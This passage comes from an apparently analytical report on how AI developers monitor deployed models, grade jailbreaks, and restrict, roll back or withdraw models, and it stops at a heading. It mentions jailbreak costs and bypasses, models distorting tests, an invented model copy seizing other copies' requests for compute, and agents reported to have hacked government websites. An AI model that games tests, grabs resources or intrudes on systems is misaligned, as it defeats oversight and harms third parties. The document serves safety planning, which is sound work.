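A developer can repeat the evaluations it ran before release, using newer tools and more skilled testers. This is the best way to catch a gradual rise in what people can get the model to do, though a model that recognises tests may still distort the results. The alarms need testing too. The NRC's standard specifications include a test in which technicians feed an artificial signal into a measuring channel, as close to the sensor as practicable, to check that the equipment responds. An AI company could send known attacks through its monitoring system, without warning the staff who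 watch it, to see whether they react.

Usage monitoring shows what people do with a model, but the meaning of an indicator can change. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) describes a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Security teams have traditionally judged attackers partly by how many techniques they use. In this sample, the least skilled attackers used about 16 and the most skilled about 20, so a trigger based on that count would have missed much of the danger. A better sign was whether someone used AI for demanding tasks late in an attack. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Some of that rise could reflect which attackers Anthropic caught, because the study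 included only banned accounts with enough detail to assess.

Outside researchers often find problems that a company's own testers miss, and their results sometimes include a number that could serve as an indicator. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit research group FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that works on more than three quarters of harmful requests in a field such as cybersecurity. It ran 1,500 attacks on each model, built from publicly documented techniques. A universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which put the cost for those models above $14,200. A developer could repeat the search after every update and set an alert for when the cost falls below a chosen amount. A high cost would not rule out a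 cheaper, unpublished method, as FAR.AI acknowledges by calling its standard a minimum.

Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI models, launched a public tracker in December with 17 benchmarks covering misuse, safeguards and the behaviour of agents. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, but says it pays for the public ones itself and keeps control of the findings. Developers will find it harder to overlook a bad result when their customers can also see it.

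These signals are only useful if someone at the company acts on them. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to the organization but dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetable for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. This is one side's account, but it describes the problem a trigger should solve. A company could promise to reproduce any credible report within a day, and to treat a successful reproduction like a failure of its own weekly test.

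O'Brien and colleagues include press reports among the sources a developer should watch. Reports of harm from customers, police or journalists are often the most convincing evidence, but they come after someone has suffered, so a plan that relies mainly on them will usually start too late.

### False alarms and missed failures

O'Brien and colleagues also point out that monitoring teams must limit both false alarms and missed failures. Doing both is hard because serious misuse is rare. Suppose the invented company handles 200 million conversations a year, of which 2,000 are serious attempts at misuse. Its monitor flags 99% of those attempts and 0.1% of everything else. That produces about 1,980 correct flags and 200,000 false ones, so only about 1% of flags are correct. A rule that restricted the model after every flag would keep it restricted permanently.

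A second check by human reviewers can increase the share of flags that are correct. Suppose the reviewers confirm 90% of the correct flags and mistakenly confirm 1% of the false ones. The company is left with about 1,780 correct flags and 2,000 false ones, so nearly half are correct. However, the two stages together miss about 220 serious attempts, compared with 20 for the monitor alone. The benefit also depends on the reviewers making different mistakes from the monitor, because the second check doesn't help with a disguised request that both miss.

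According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic set the classifiers for Claude Fable 5 to block many requests that were probably harmless, leaving a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. The margin annoys legitimate users, but it can also help the developer tell an alert from a breach. If someone gets past the classifier but reaches only material inside the margin, the developer learns of a weakness before anyone has reached the most dangerous material.

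The more drastic the response, the fewer false alarms it makes sense to accept. An alert that leads to a day of investigation can be wrong most of the time. A withdrawal that cuts off hospitals should rest on much better evidence, unless the possible harm is so great that waiting for that evidence would be worse. Too many false alarms may also lead the people who receive them to stop taking them seriously.

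### The time budget

A developer can work out how quickly it must respond from the amount of harm its safety case allows. The invented company's ceiling is 0.5 expected serious harms a year, and normal operation accounts for 0.2, which leaves 0.3. The jailbreak raises the rate to 10 harms a year, or 9.8 more than normal. If the jailbreak works for a fraction *t* of the year, the expected total is 0.2 + 9.8*t*. To stay within the ceiling:

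0.2 + 9.8*t* ≤ 0.5, so *t* ≤ 0.3 / 9.8 ≈ 0.031 years, or about 11 days.

This is less than the 18 days it would take to use up the company's whole annual allowance, because the company has to leave room for the harm it expects during the rest of the year. The figure holds only if there is no other failure that year. If the company takes nine days to deal with this jailbreak, it will have only about two days for another one as serious.

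Detection, decision and execution must all fit into the budget:

time to detect + time to decide + time to execute ≤ time budget

The time budget runs from when attackers begin to use the jailbreak, which may be long before the company hears about it, until the response works. The NRC's standard specifications define the response time of safety equipment in much the same way, from when a reading crosses its set point until the equipment can do its job, including any delay while a diesel generator starts. An AI company should likewise count the hours a change takes to reach every server and cloud partner.

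Under the invented company's rules, the weekly test may come seven days after the jailbreak appears. The restriction can take another three days, and if it fails, withdrawal must follow within one more day. These 11 days use the whole budget, so the company will exceed it if the first test misses the jailbreak. The chance of a miss is about 4% even when the red-teamers know the technique. Testing twice a week would be safer.

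Smaller failures are harder to detect, but they also leave more time:

| True pass rate | Extra expected harms per year | Time budget | Chance that one weekly test reaches the breach level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.3 | 1 year | 3% |
| 1% | 1.8 | 61 days | 26% |
| 5% | 9.8 | 11 days | 96% |

At a pass rate of 1%, eight weekly tests have about a 91% chance of reaching the breach level at least once, and they fit within the 61 days.

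A partial fix can give the company time to find a better one, as long as it doesn't mistake the temporary restriction for a solution. Suppose the company cuts the pass rate from 5% to 1% after six days. By then it has used about 0.16 of its 0.3 spare harms, and the rest will last about 28 days at the lower rate.

The budget shrinks quickly if a single event could be catastrophic. Suppose the jailbreak also makes possible an attack that the company considers as bad as 1,000 ordinary serious harms, and that its original safety case had ruled out. The company measures everything in ordinary harms and keeps the same ceiling. Its time budget now depends on how many of the ten expected harms a year would be catastrophic:

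| Share of harms that are catastrophic | Time budget |
|---|---|
| None | 11 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.5 days |
| 1 in 100 | 1 day |
| 1 in 10 | 2.6 hours |

A weekly test can't meet a budget of one day, and a meeting of executives may not fit into 2.6 hours. The company would need automatic detection and an action that starts without a meeting. If that would still be too slow, no trigger can make the safety case sound, and the company would have to show before release that the safeguards will hold, or keep the dangerous ability out of users' reach. An average is also a poor guide to an irreversible disaster, since several years without harm can't make up for one. The calculation also assumes that harm stops when access stops, but a user may have saved a dangerous answer and can act on it later.

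### Grading jailbreaks

Some jailbreaks justify a stronger response than others, so developers need a way to sort them. In June 2026, after the US government responded to a reported jailbreak of Fable 5 by imposing export controls, Anthropic proposed a severity scale that it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It suggested four criteria. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available. Breadth is the number of different attacks the same technique works for. Ease of weaponisation is how little human effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack. Discoverability is how easily someone can obtain the technique.

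A more detailed draft from Anthropic followed in July. It adds up the scores for the four criteria to place a jailbreak on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores would have been. Otherwise, reviewers can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has produced one exceptionally dangerous result, if no fix is likely soon, or if it becomes worse when combined with other known weaknesses. Not letting reviewers lower the level is a sensible protection against commercial pressure, although a company could still give low scores at the start.

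Capability gain is measured against the tools available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell then would have rated as serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would now rate as CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

This moving baseline is reasonable for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, because restricting one model achieves little if attackers can get the same help from many others. It works less well for a safety case that sets an absolute limit on harm. If every developer's model gradually becomes more dangerous, each jailbreak may add little to what other models already offer, while the total danger keeps growing. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged in *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that which baseline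 to use was still an open question. A developer that uses the scale should therefore also check every jailbreak, even one graded zero, against the claims in its own safety case.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released its own version of the jailbreak scale, which scores four very similar criteria from zero to three. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the capability gain score limits how much the other scores can matter, and that its top score means the jailbroken model is about as capable as one without safeguards. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the scale in the meantime.

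The sharpest criticism of Anthropic's proposed scale comes from people who have used the older one it was modelled on, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that organisations relied too heavily on CVSS scores, which don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what the affected system does. It cites research which found that choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. Anthropic's scale could have the same problem, since the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. The article also objects to AI companies owning a scale that rates their own products, and would prefer an independent standards body to own it.

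According to Kumari, in *Explained*, Microsoft recommends judging an incident's severity by its consequences, such as access to private data, and not by the jailbreak technique alone. This works well for assessing an incident afterwards, but a trigger based on consequences would start the response only once the damage had begun. A developer can avoid this by recording in advance which tools and data each deployment gives the model, and adjusting the grade for each deployment.

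A grade also has to lead to an action by a deadline. In June, Anthropic promised to begin deploying preliminary measures immediately after confirming that a jailbreak belonged to the most severe class. Its example was a jailbreak that attackers were already using to devastate power grids or banks. It also announced a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, which should speed up detection. But a long dispute about severity could delay the response, because the promise applies only after confirmation. In the reactor specifications, deadlines run from discovery. An AI developer could do the same by giving every credible report a provisional grade within hours and acting on that grade until it has a better one.

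### Ambiguous signals

Often a developer can neither confirm nor rule out a breach. The reported jailbreak of Fable 5 was one such disputed case. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same software vulnerabilities, and concluded that the jailbreak had exposed only routine defensive work. It still trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, even though the classifier also blocked a larger number of harmless requests.

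Companies have good reasons not to treat every doubt as a breach. Many reports are wrong, and customers suffer when a service they rely on gets worse. If one alarming message were enough to shut down a model, a rival or a prankster could do so at will. But the harm from a real jailbreak accumulates even if the company isn't convinced that the jailbreak exists.

The choice is easier if the company has a mild response available. Suppose it considers one serious harm as bad as 1,000 days of a mild restriction, and a day of withdrawal as bad as ten days of that restriction. The restriction would halve the extra harm from the jailbreak, and withdrawal would end it. Since a real jailbreak causes about 0.027 extra serious harms a day, the restriction is worthwhile if the chance that the jailbreak is real exceeds about 7%, and withdrawal becomes the better choice above about 67%. The exact thresholds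 depend on how the company weighs its customers' inconvenience against harm to strangers, and it has an incentive to give the inconvenience too much weight. But for any plausible weights, a mild, reversible response requires much less than proof.

Under the NRC's standard specifications, if reactor operators don't detect a particular gas when calculating the radioactivity of coolant, they assume it is present at the smallest amount their instruments could have detected. The invented company could treat its tests similarly. If it makes 300 realistic attempts with the reported jailbreak and none succeeds, it can be 95% confident only that the pass rate is below about 1%. It should plan as if the rate were 1%, which gives it a time budget of 61 days from the jailbreak's first possible use. In that time, it needs about 900 more attempts without a success to bring the upper limit down to 0.25%.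 If it can't settle the question by then, it should respond as it would to a confirmed breach.

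## Restricting a model and rolling it back

A developer needs mild measures to act on suspicion alone. O'Brien and colleagues list 20 measures, from blocking a single user to destroying the model. A developer can combine them and start them by hand or automatically. They work only while the developer controls access to the model, so it can't use them to recall published weights.

The paper sorts the measures into five categories. It doesn't connect them to parts of a safety case, but each category suits a particular kind of failure:

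| Category | Measures | What has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block certain people or groups; admit only approved ones | A claim about who can reach the model |
| Frequency | Cap the model's calls to other software, users' prompts, the number of users, or the number of applications built on the model | An assumption about the scale of use |
| Capabilities and features | Shorten the text the model can consider at once; reset long sessions; limit customers' further training of the model; filter its answers; train away a dangerous ability; limit how many users one running copy deals with; limit independent action | A claim that the model lacks an ability, or that safeguards contain it |
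| Purposes | Ban high-stakes applications; offer narrower versions; limit tools | An assumption about where and how people use the model |
| Shutdown | Remove the model from the market; cut the power; destroy the model and its associated systems; bar its return until an independent review approves | The top claim, when no milder measure can restore it |

The categories reduce different parts of the invented company's estimate of harm. Limits on users and frequency mainly reduce the number of attempts. Filters reduce the share of attempts that succeed, and limits on tools or purposes reduce the damage a successful attempt can do.

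After the jailbreak, the company expects 10 serious harms a year against a ceiling of 0.5, so it has to cut the risk by a factor of 20. If it admits only approved customers and this keeps out 90% of attackers, it still expects one harm a year. A filter that stops half of the remaining attacks would bring the figure to 0.5. That assumes the filter works as well against attackers who got through the approval process, but they are probably more skilled than average.

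To restrict users, a developer has to know who they are, which is hardest when they reach the model through another company's application. Approving customers before an emergency helps because the developer can then shut out everyone else without first working out whom to trust. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot in February for people who use OpenAI's models for security work. OpenAI also tells customers of GPT-6 Cyber to register their internet addresses before they send any requests.

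Frequency limits work best against attackers who need many tries. If each try has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 tries but only about a 10% chance within 10. If a jailbreak works the first time, the limit does little except slow what the attacker does next.

One way to limit a model's capabilities is to train away a dangerous ability. O'Brien and colleagues point out that one common method, training on people's ratings of answers, only steers the model away from dangerous answers and leaves the ability in place. A developer that uses this method can't go back to arguing that the model is incapable of harm. Its safety case has to treat the training as a safeguard and show that the safeguard works.

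A ban on high-stakes uses is weaker still, because customers can break it unless the developer checks what they do. Removing a tool is more dependable, since an agent that has lost access to a company's files can't delete them even if it tries.

Developers also have to decide whether to tell users about a restriction. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 visibly redirected some cybersecurity and biology requests to a less powerful model. Under another restriction, which Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, the model gave deliberately weakened answers without telling the user. Critics objected that a tool should either do what the user asks or say that it won't. Hiding a restriction may give attackers less information for getting around it, but it also leaves honest customers relying on weakened answers.

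### Three invented emergencies

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the choice between partial and full measures with three invented companies. One had raised its hourly limit on prompts, which made its model useful to spies. It restores the old limit but exempts approved customers in critical settings, such as emergency services. It then spends several months identifying the attackers and adding further restrictions before it raises the limit again. A partial measure is enough because the company knows what changed and can reverse it.

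The next company has offered its model safely for six months when another developer's weights leak. People use the leaked model to devise attacks on the company's filters, and the company can't repair the filters fast enough. It considers limiting the service to approved customers, but attackers could use the leaked model to break into those customers' accounts, so the company removes the model for everyone.

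In the last scenario, a model with internet access starts giving answers unrelated to users' questions. An automatic limit cuts off all but a few essential customers once 3% of answers are marked as unsatisfactory. The remaining customers still get unrelated answers to about 15% of their requests, so the staff realize that the restriction hasn't removed the cause and shut the model down. They later discover that one copy of the model had taken over requests meant for other copies in order to get more computing power. The company then declines to bring back any earlier model until it knows whether that model would do the same.

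The automatic limit may be slower than it looks. Only about a tenth of the unrelated answers go directly to people who can mark them. If the company counts marks as a share of all answers, a fault affecting 15% of answers produces a marked share of at most 1.5%. That share reaches 3% only when the fault affects 30% of answers, about an hour later in the story. If the company counts marks as a share of only the answers that people see, the limit works almost at once.

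The scenarios suggest that a partial measure is reasonable when the developer can explain what failed and why the measure would correct it. But the scenarios are fictional, and the companies in them always diagnose the failure correctly. A real company may restrict the wrong feature, so it should test whether each restriction works. The last company did this in effect when it kept monitoring the customers who still had access.

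### What a rollback replaces

A rollback replaces a deployed model or safeguard with an earlier version. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a previous model as one possible fallback for customers, though rollback isn't one of the 20 measures. In one of their examples, someone uses a model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer keeps the model available only to approved customers in critical settings and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it fixes the problem.

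Developers can revert several parts of a system, some faster than others. Restoring earlier weights undoes the latest round of training, but every server has to load them. The system instructions, text that the developer places before every conversation, are much quicker to change. Changing them affects what the model does but not what it has learned, so this is better suited to reducing a problem than to removing it. The developer can also restore an earlier classifier or disconnect a tool added after the original tests.

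Developers sometimes roll back a safeguard because it blocks too much, and restoring the older classifier can then increase the risk. Vaughan (2026), one person's account on a personal website, describes an emergency rollback within four days in July 2026 and links it to version 0.144.0 of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and to safety checks that blocked legitimate work. A developer that restores an older safeguard still needs to check that it supports the claims in the current safety case.

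The parts also depend on one another. A developer that restores last spring's weights but keeps the web browser it added in the summer creates a combination that nobody has tested. It is safer to store the weights, instructions, classifiers, tools and settings as one version and restore them all at once.

Some developers apply a small rollback by sending individual requests to an older model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that requests which look like risky cybersecurity work may go to GPT-5.2. It acknowledges that the company's systems can mistake legitimate work for an attack. Because the older model is always handling real traffic, the company knows that it works. But the system can reroute a risky request only if it detects it, so a well-disguised one would still reach the newer model.

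### What has to be ready

A rollback requires an old version that the developer can still run. Storing weights is cheap, but serving millions of people requires many chips, and a developer wants those chips for its newest models. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) reports that OpenAI generally retires models two generations back to free computing power. OpenAI set 23 December 2026 as the date for removing GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT. Under this policy, the immediate predecessor normally stays in service. If that predecessor has the same fault as the current model, the developer may have no sound version running.

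In June 2026, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US export-control order. Its less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available (Fortune, 2026), so customers could switch to them. Even if an older model is already in service, it needs enough spare capacity to take the extra traffic.

The speed of the switch matters too. Suppose the invented company replaces its model evenly over 24 hours. The company should count all 24 hours as exposure, not 12, even though the faulty new version handles only half the requests on average. An attacker who gets the old version can keep trying until a request reaches a server that still runs the new one. A day is a small part of an 11-day time budget, but if the budget is 2.6 hours, the company would have to refuse requests until the old version is ready.

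OpenAI (2026) describes a rollback that it had to carry out twice. On 25 July 2026, a change to its settings was incompatible with a service that was already running, and some users had trouble with ChatGPT and other products. The fault affected availability, not safety. Engineers restored the old settings by about 2:50 a.m., some 50 minutes after the trouble began. A bug then prevented them from properly blocking the bad settings, and an automated system installed them again. The second disruption lasted from about 4:24 to 4:58 a.m., when the engineers repeated the rollback and successfully blocked the bad settings.

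A developer could make the same mistake with a dangerous model and might take longer to notice, because a dangerous model can appear to work perfectly. The plan should therefore include a way to stop the withdrawn version from going back into service, and a check some hours later that it hasn't.

Testing a switch only internally, without real users, isn't enough. In another outage, OpenAI found that a change which had worked in internal tests behaved differently in the live service. Users whose logins failed kept retrying, which added to the load and slowed recovery in one region. Services began to recover as soon as engineers turned the change off, at about 1:01 p.m., but that region didn't recover until about 3:05 p.m. A safety rollback may also take longer in some regions than in others, so the time budget has to allow for the slowest.

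Finally, the developer needs a record of who uses which version. Business customers often fix their software to one version of a model so that its behaviour doesn't change unexpectedly. If the developer only changes the default, those customers keep using the faulty version. Other customers may have trained their own variants of that version or use it through a cloud company. O'Brien and colleagues recommend tracking who has access, by what means, and where the model runs.

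Some customers also have their own switching systems. On 20 July 2026, GitHub, which hosts software projects, automatically rerouted requests when an outside provider began returning errors for GPT-5.3 Codex (GitHub, 2026). Such rerouting protects customers from outages, but in a safety emergency the developer would need to make sure it didn't send people to another copy of the model the developer was trying to replace.

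### OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update

The best-known rollback of a chatbot took place in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, so it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI recognised that this could raise concerns about mental health and risky behaviour. However, this behavioural fault did not breach a catastrophic-risk threshold.

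OpenAI published two accounts. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which appeared late on 29 April according to VentureBeat (2025), the company blamed its focus on short-term feedback from users. In the fuller account of 2 May, it described several training changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

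A few of OpenAI's expert testers said before release that the model felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. The model did well in its other tests and in a trial with a small number of users. The company trusted these results over its testers' impressions and later called this the wrong decision.

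The trial was poor evidence on this point because people tend to like a chatbot that agrees with them, so a sycophantic model was likely to do well. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, users' approval didn't distinguish much between a helpful model and a flattering one.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from users' comments and its own data that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system instructions to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. The episode lasted about five days, and detection took roughly three of them.

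OpenAI sensibly used a quick partial remedy while it prepared the slower, more complete one. Its detection time is less reassuring, because sycophancy is easy for ordinary users to see. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) recalls that people were sharing screenshots of it. A jailbreak may take longer to detect, since someone who finds a useful one has good reason to keep quiet.

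Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when it couldn't measure them precisely. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' judgement and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. These changes should help OpenAI catch similar faults before release. OpenAI said much less about how it would reverse a release faster.

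### Whether the earlier version is safe

The argument for rollback has three parts, each of which can be wrong: the developer had shown that the old version was safe enough, the trouble arrived with the new version, and restoring the old version should therefore restore the old level of risk.

When a developer rolls back to an older version, that version's safety case may no longer hold, since the changes that undermine any approval over time affect older models too. The developer has to check the old case against current conditions, ideally before every new release, when it has time.

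OpenAI had good reason to think the previous version of GPT-4o was more balanced than the update, but that didn't make the previous version safe. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that signs of trouble appeared in March 2025, a month before the update, when OpenAI's leaders were receiving puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) reports that OpenAI was retiring GPT-4o in February 2026, after eight lawsuits alleged that its overly affirming answers had contributed to suicides and mental health crises. The OECD summary, which is marked as AI-generated, doesn't specify which version was involved, and allegations aren't findings. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a fault began with the update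 in which it first became obvious.

A rollback also brings back any problems that the new version had solved. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make it briefer and less flattering. Infobae reports that the updated model made more factual errors than its predecessor on all six of OpenAI's measures, and that its score on a test of mental health conversations fell from 51.73 to 48.68. Reversing the update would presumably restore some accuracy but undo some of the improvement in tone. That trade is tolerable when both faults are minor, but rolling back a version that fixed a serious jailbreak would make the model vulnerable to it again.

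The older version may also have the same fault. Successive models often have similar training and the same classifiers, so a jailbreak that works on one may well work on the other. Before switching, a developer should try the reported jailbreak on the version it plans to restore. This test may take only a few hours, and without it the developer could spend a day replacing one vulnerable model with another.

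A rollback can help even when the same jailbreak works on both versions, provided the older model is less capable. Suppose the invented company faces 2,000 attempts a year and 5% get past the safeguards of either version, but only 1% of successes with the old version lead to serious harm, compared with 10% for the new one. The expected number of harms falls from 10 a year to 2,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 1. That is still twice what the safety case allows, so the company would also need to restrict the older model.

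Finally, replacing a model doesn't undo what it has already done. An agent may have changed files, sent messages or started programs that keep running. Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised for a June incident in which its models hacked Australian government websites, gained access to non-public data and added files to the server. Switching to another version of the model would not have removed those files. In the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI also found that its models had reached systems belonging to others, which it can't simply restore to an earlier state.

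A developer that rolls back an agent should stop its unfinished tasks, cancel its passwords and access keys, and review the record of its actions. Otherwise the older model may pick up the newer one's notes and carry on with the same plan. Chatbots can have a milder form of this problem. OpenAI observed that in some cases the information ChatGPT stored about a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this was widespread. Restoring old weights doesn't by itself delete that information.

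When no earlier version is clearly sound, a developer can restrict the current one while it works on a repair. OpenAI did this in 2026 with a model it was using internally. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI paused the model when problems emerged, used the failures to build better tests and safeguards, and then restored limited access. The first controls were deliberately strict, and OpenAI later relaxed them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. That is encouraging, but it is the company's own assessment over a short period. Interrupting a model's use is also far easier when the users are the company's own staff rather than millions of customers.

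## Withdrawing a model and returning it to service

Withdrawing a model means ending access for all or nearly all of its users. A developer has to do this when no restriction will bring the risk back within the limit in its safety case. The invented company could reach exactly its limit of 0.5 expected harms a year by admitting only approved customers and filtering out half of the remaining attacks. If the filter stops only a quarter of those attacks, because the attackers who got through the approval process are unusually skilled, the company still expects 0.75 harms a year and has to withdraw the model unless it has something else to try.

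Withdrawal may also be necessary when the developer can't explain the failure and so can't tell which users, tools or features to restrict. In other cases the developer knows what to restrict but has no way to do it, which is why Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026.

### Cutting off access

A developer can refuse every request for the model on its own service, but it first has to know every way requests arrive. People may have conversations open, agents may be halfway through long tasks, and customers may have trained their own variants. The developer's staff should also lose access, except those who need the model to investigate the fault. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI can stop a model's output in its research systems within 35 seconds of an instruction. Stopping a model on a public service will usually take longer, because other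 companies control part of the service.

When a cloud provider sells the model on its own platform, the developer has to ask the provider to switch it off. The contract should therefore set a deadline in hours and name a contact who is on duty at all times. If the contract instead allows two working days and the invented company sends its request on a Friday evening, the model could stay available until Tuesday evening. That would use up four days of an 11-day time budget.

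Customer contracts also need to give the developer the right to suspend a model without notice for safety reasons. Otherwise, its lawyers may spend the first day of an emergency working out how much the company will owe. Customers are more likely to accept such a clause if it also specifies what the developer will offer them during the suspension.

Advance notice helps customers, but if the invented company announces that the model will be withdrawn in 48 hours, people who know the jailbreak may rush to use it. If they make ten times as many attempts as usual, the company can expect about 0.55 serious harms in those two days, more than its safety case allows in a year. It is safer to cut access first and tell customers immediately afterwards which model has been withdrawn, what still works and when they will hear more.

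Customers may not know that they use a withdrawn model. After Anthropic suspended access to two models, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to look for indirect connections, such as sales software or coding tools that send requests to a model in the background. Some of these tools switch to a developer's newest model automatically. The firm also told customers to check whether any supplier was still sending requests to the suspended models, and to record when access stopped and what replaced it.

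### Dependence and fallbacks

Withdrawing a model does more harm when more people rely on it. Given how the hypothetical company weighed serious harms against lost service, withdrawal became the better choice once it was about 67% sure that the jailbreak was real.

Now suppose that customers come to depend on the model so heavily that a day of withdrawal is as bad as 20 days of mild restriction, rather than ten. Each day, the jailbreak causes extra harm equivalent to about 27 days of restriction, and restricting the model prevents half of it. Withdrawal would prevent the other half, equivalent to about 13 days of restriction, but would add disruption equivalent to 19. On these figures, the company should keep the restricted model running even if it is certain that the jailbreak is real. It would still expect about five serious harms a year, ten times its ceiling.

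The company has to prepare fallbacks before the jailbreak appears, whether other models, other software or people who can take over. If good fallbacks halved the damage from an outage, withdrawal would again be the better choice above 67%.

People are a poor fallback if nobody has kept them available. A hospital might use the model to sort 2,000 patient messages a day by urgency. If a nurse needs three minutes for each message, doing this without the model would take 100 hours a day, or about 13 nurses on eight-hour shifts. The hospital may have had those nurses when it introduced the model, but after a year it has probably given them other work. It could still plan to check only messages that mention certain symptoms, and to tell other patients to telephone.

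Another model can take over faster, but an older model from the same developer may share the fault, and one from a competitor may behave differently. Greenberg Traurig warned customers that before switching they might have to review data-handling restrictions, promises to their own clients, validation procedures and industry rules. A hospital that completes this review in advance can switch within hours.

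A developer can also exempt a few essential customers from the withdrawal. If these customers account for 1% of serious attempts at misuse, the invented company would expect 0.1 harms a year from leaving them connected, well below its ceiling. But attackers who lose their own access may try to break into the exempt accounts, which could raise that share. Each exemption should last only until the customer's fallback is working.

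### The removal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on Friday 12 June, says the company received an export-control directive from the US government at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that day. The directive told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including its own employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic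 had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig called this the first known US use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model.

The directive followed a report from researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

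Little of the government's reasoning is on record. Anthropic said the directive cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern, and that officials had provided evidence only orally. The risk-analysis company RANE (2026) reported that Amazon had shared its findings with the Trump administration, and that the White House was worried about China gaining access. RANE described the jailbreak as a route to Mythos 5, whereas Anthropic described it as a bypass of Fable 5. Both could be describing the same thing, because anyone who fully removed Fable 5's safeguards would have something close to Mythos 5. If officials believed the jailbreak did this, their alarm is understandable.

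Anthropic denied that the jailbreak did this. It had said at launch that it expected narrow jailbreaks and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually. In its view, the Amazon researchers had found a narrow one that helped only with routine defensive work. It complied with the directive but argued that such a finding shouldn't lead to the recall of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic wrote that if the government applied the same standard to every company, new releases of frontier models would essentially stop.

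Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process, set out in statute and based on technical facts. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, questions whether governments should intervene in releases at all, since they might then allow only a few models. It agrees, however, that any intervention should follow a predictable process. The article discloses that Andrew Ng, who is part of DeepLearning.AI, sits on Amazon's board.

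### Whether the safety case had failed

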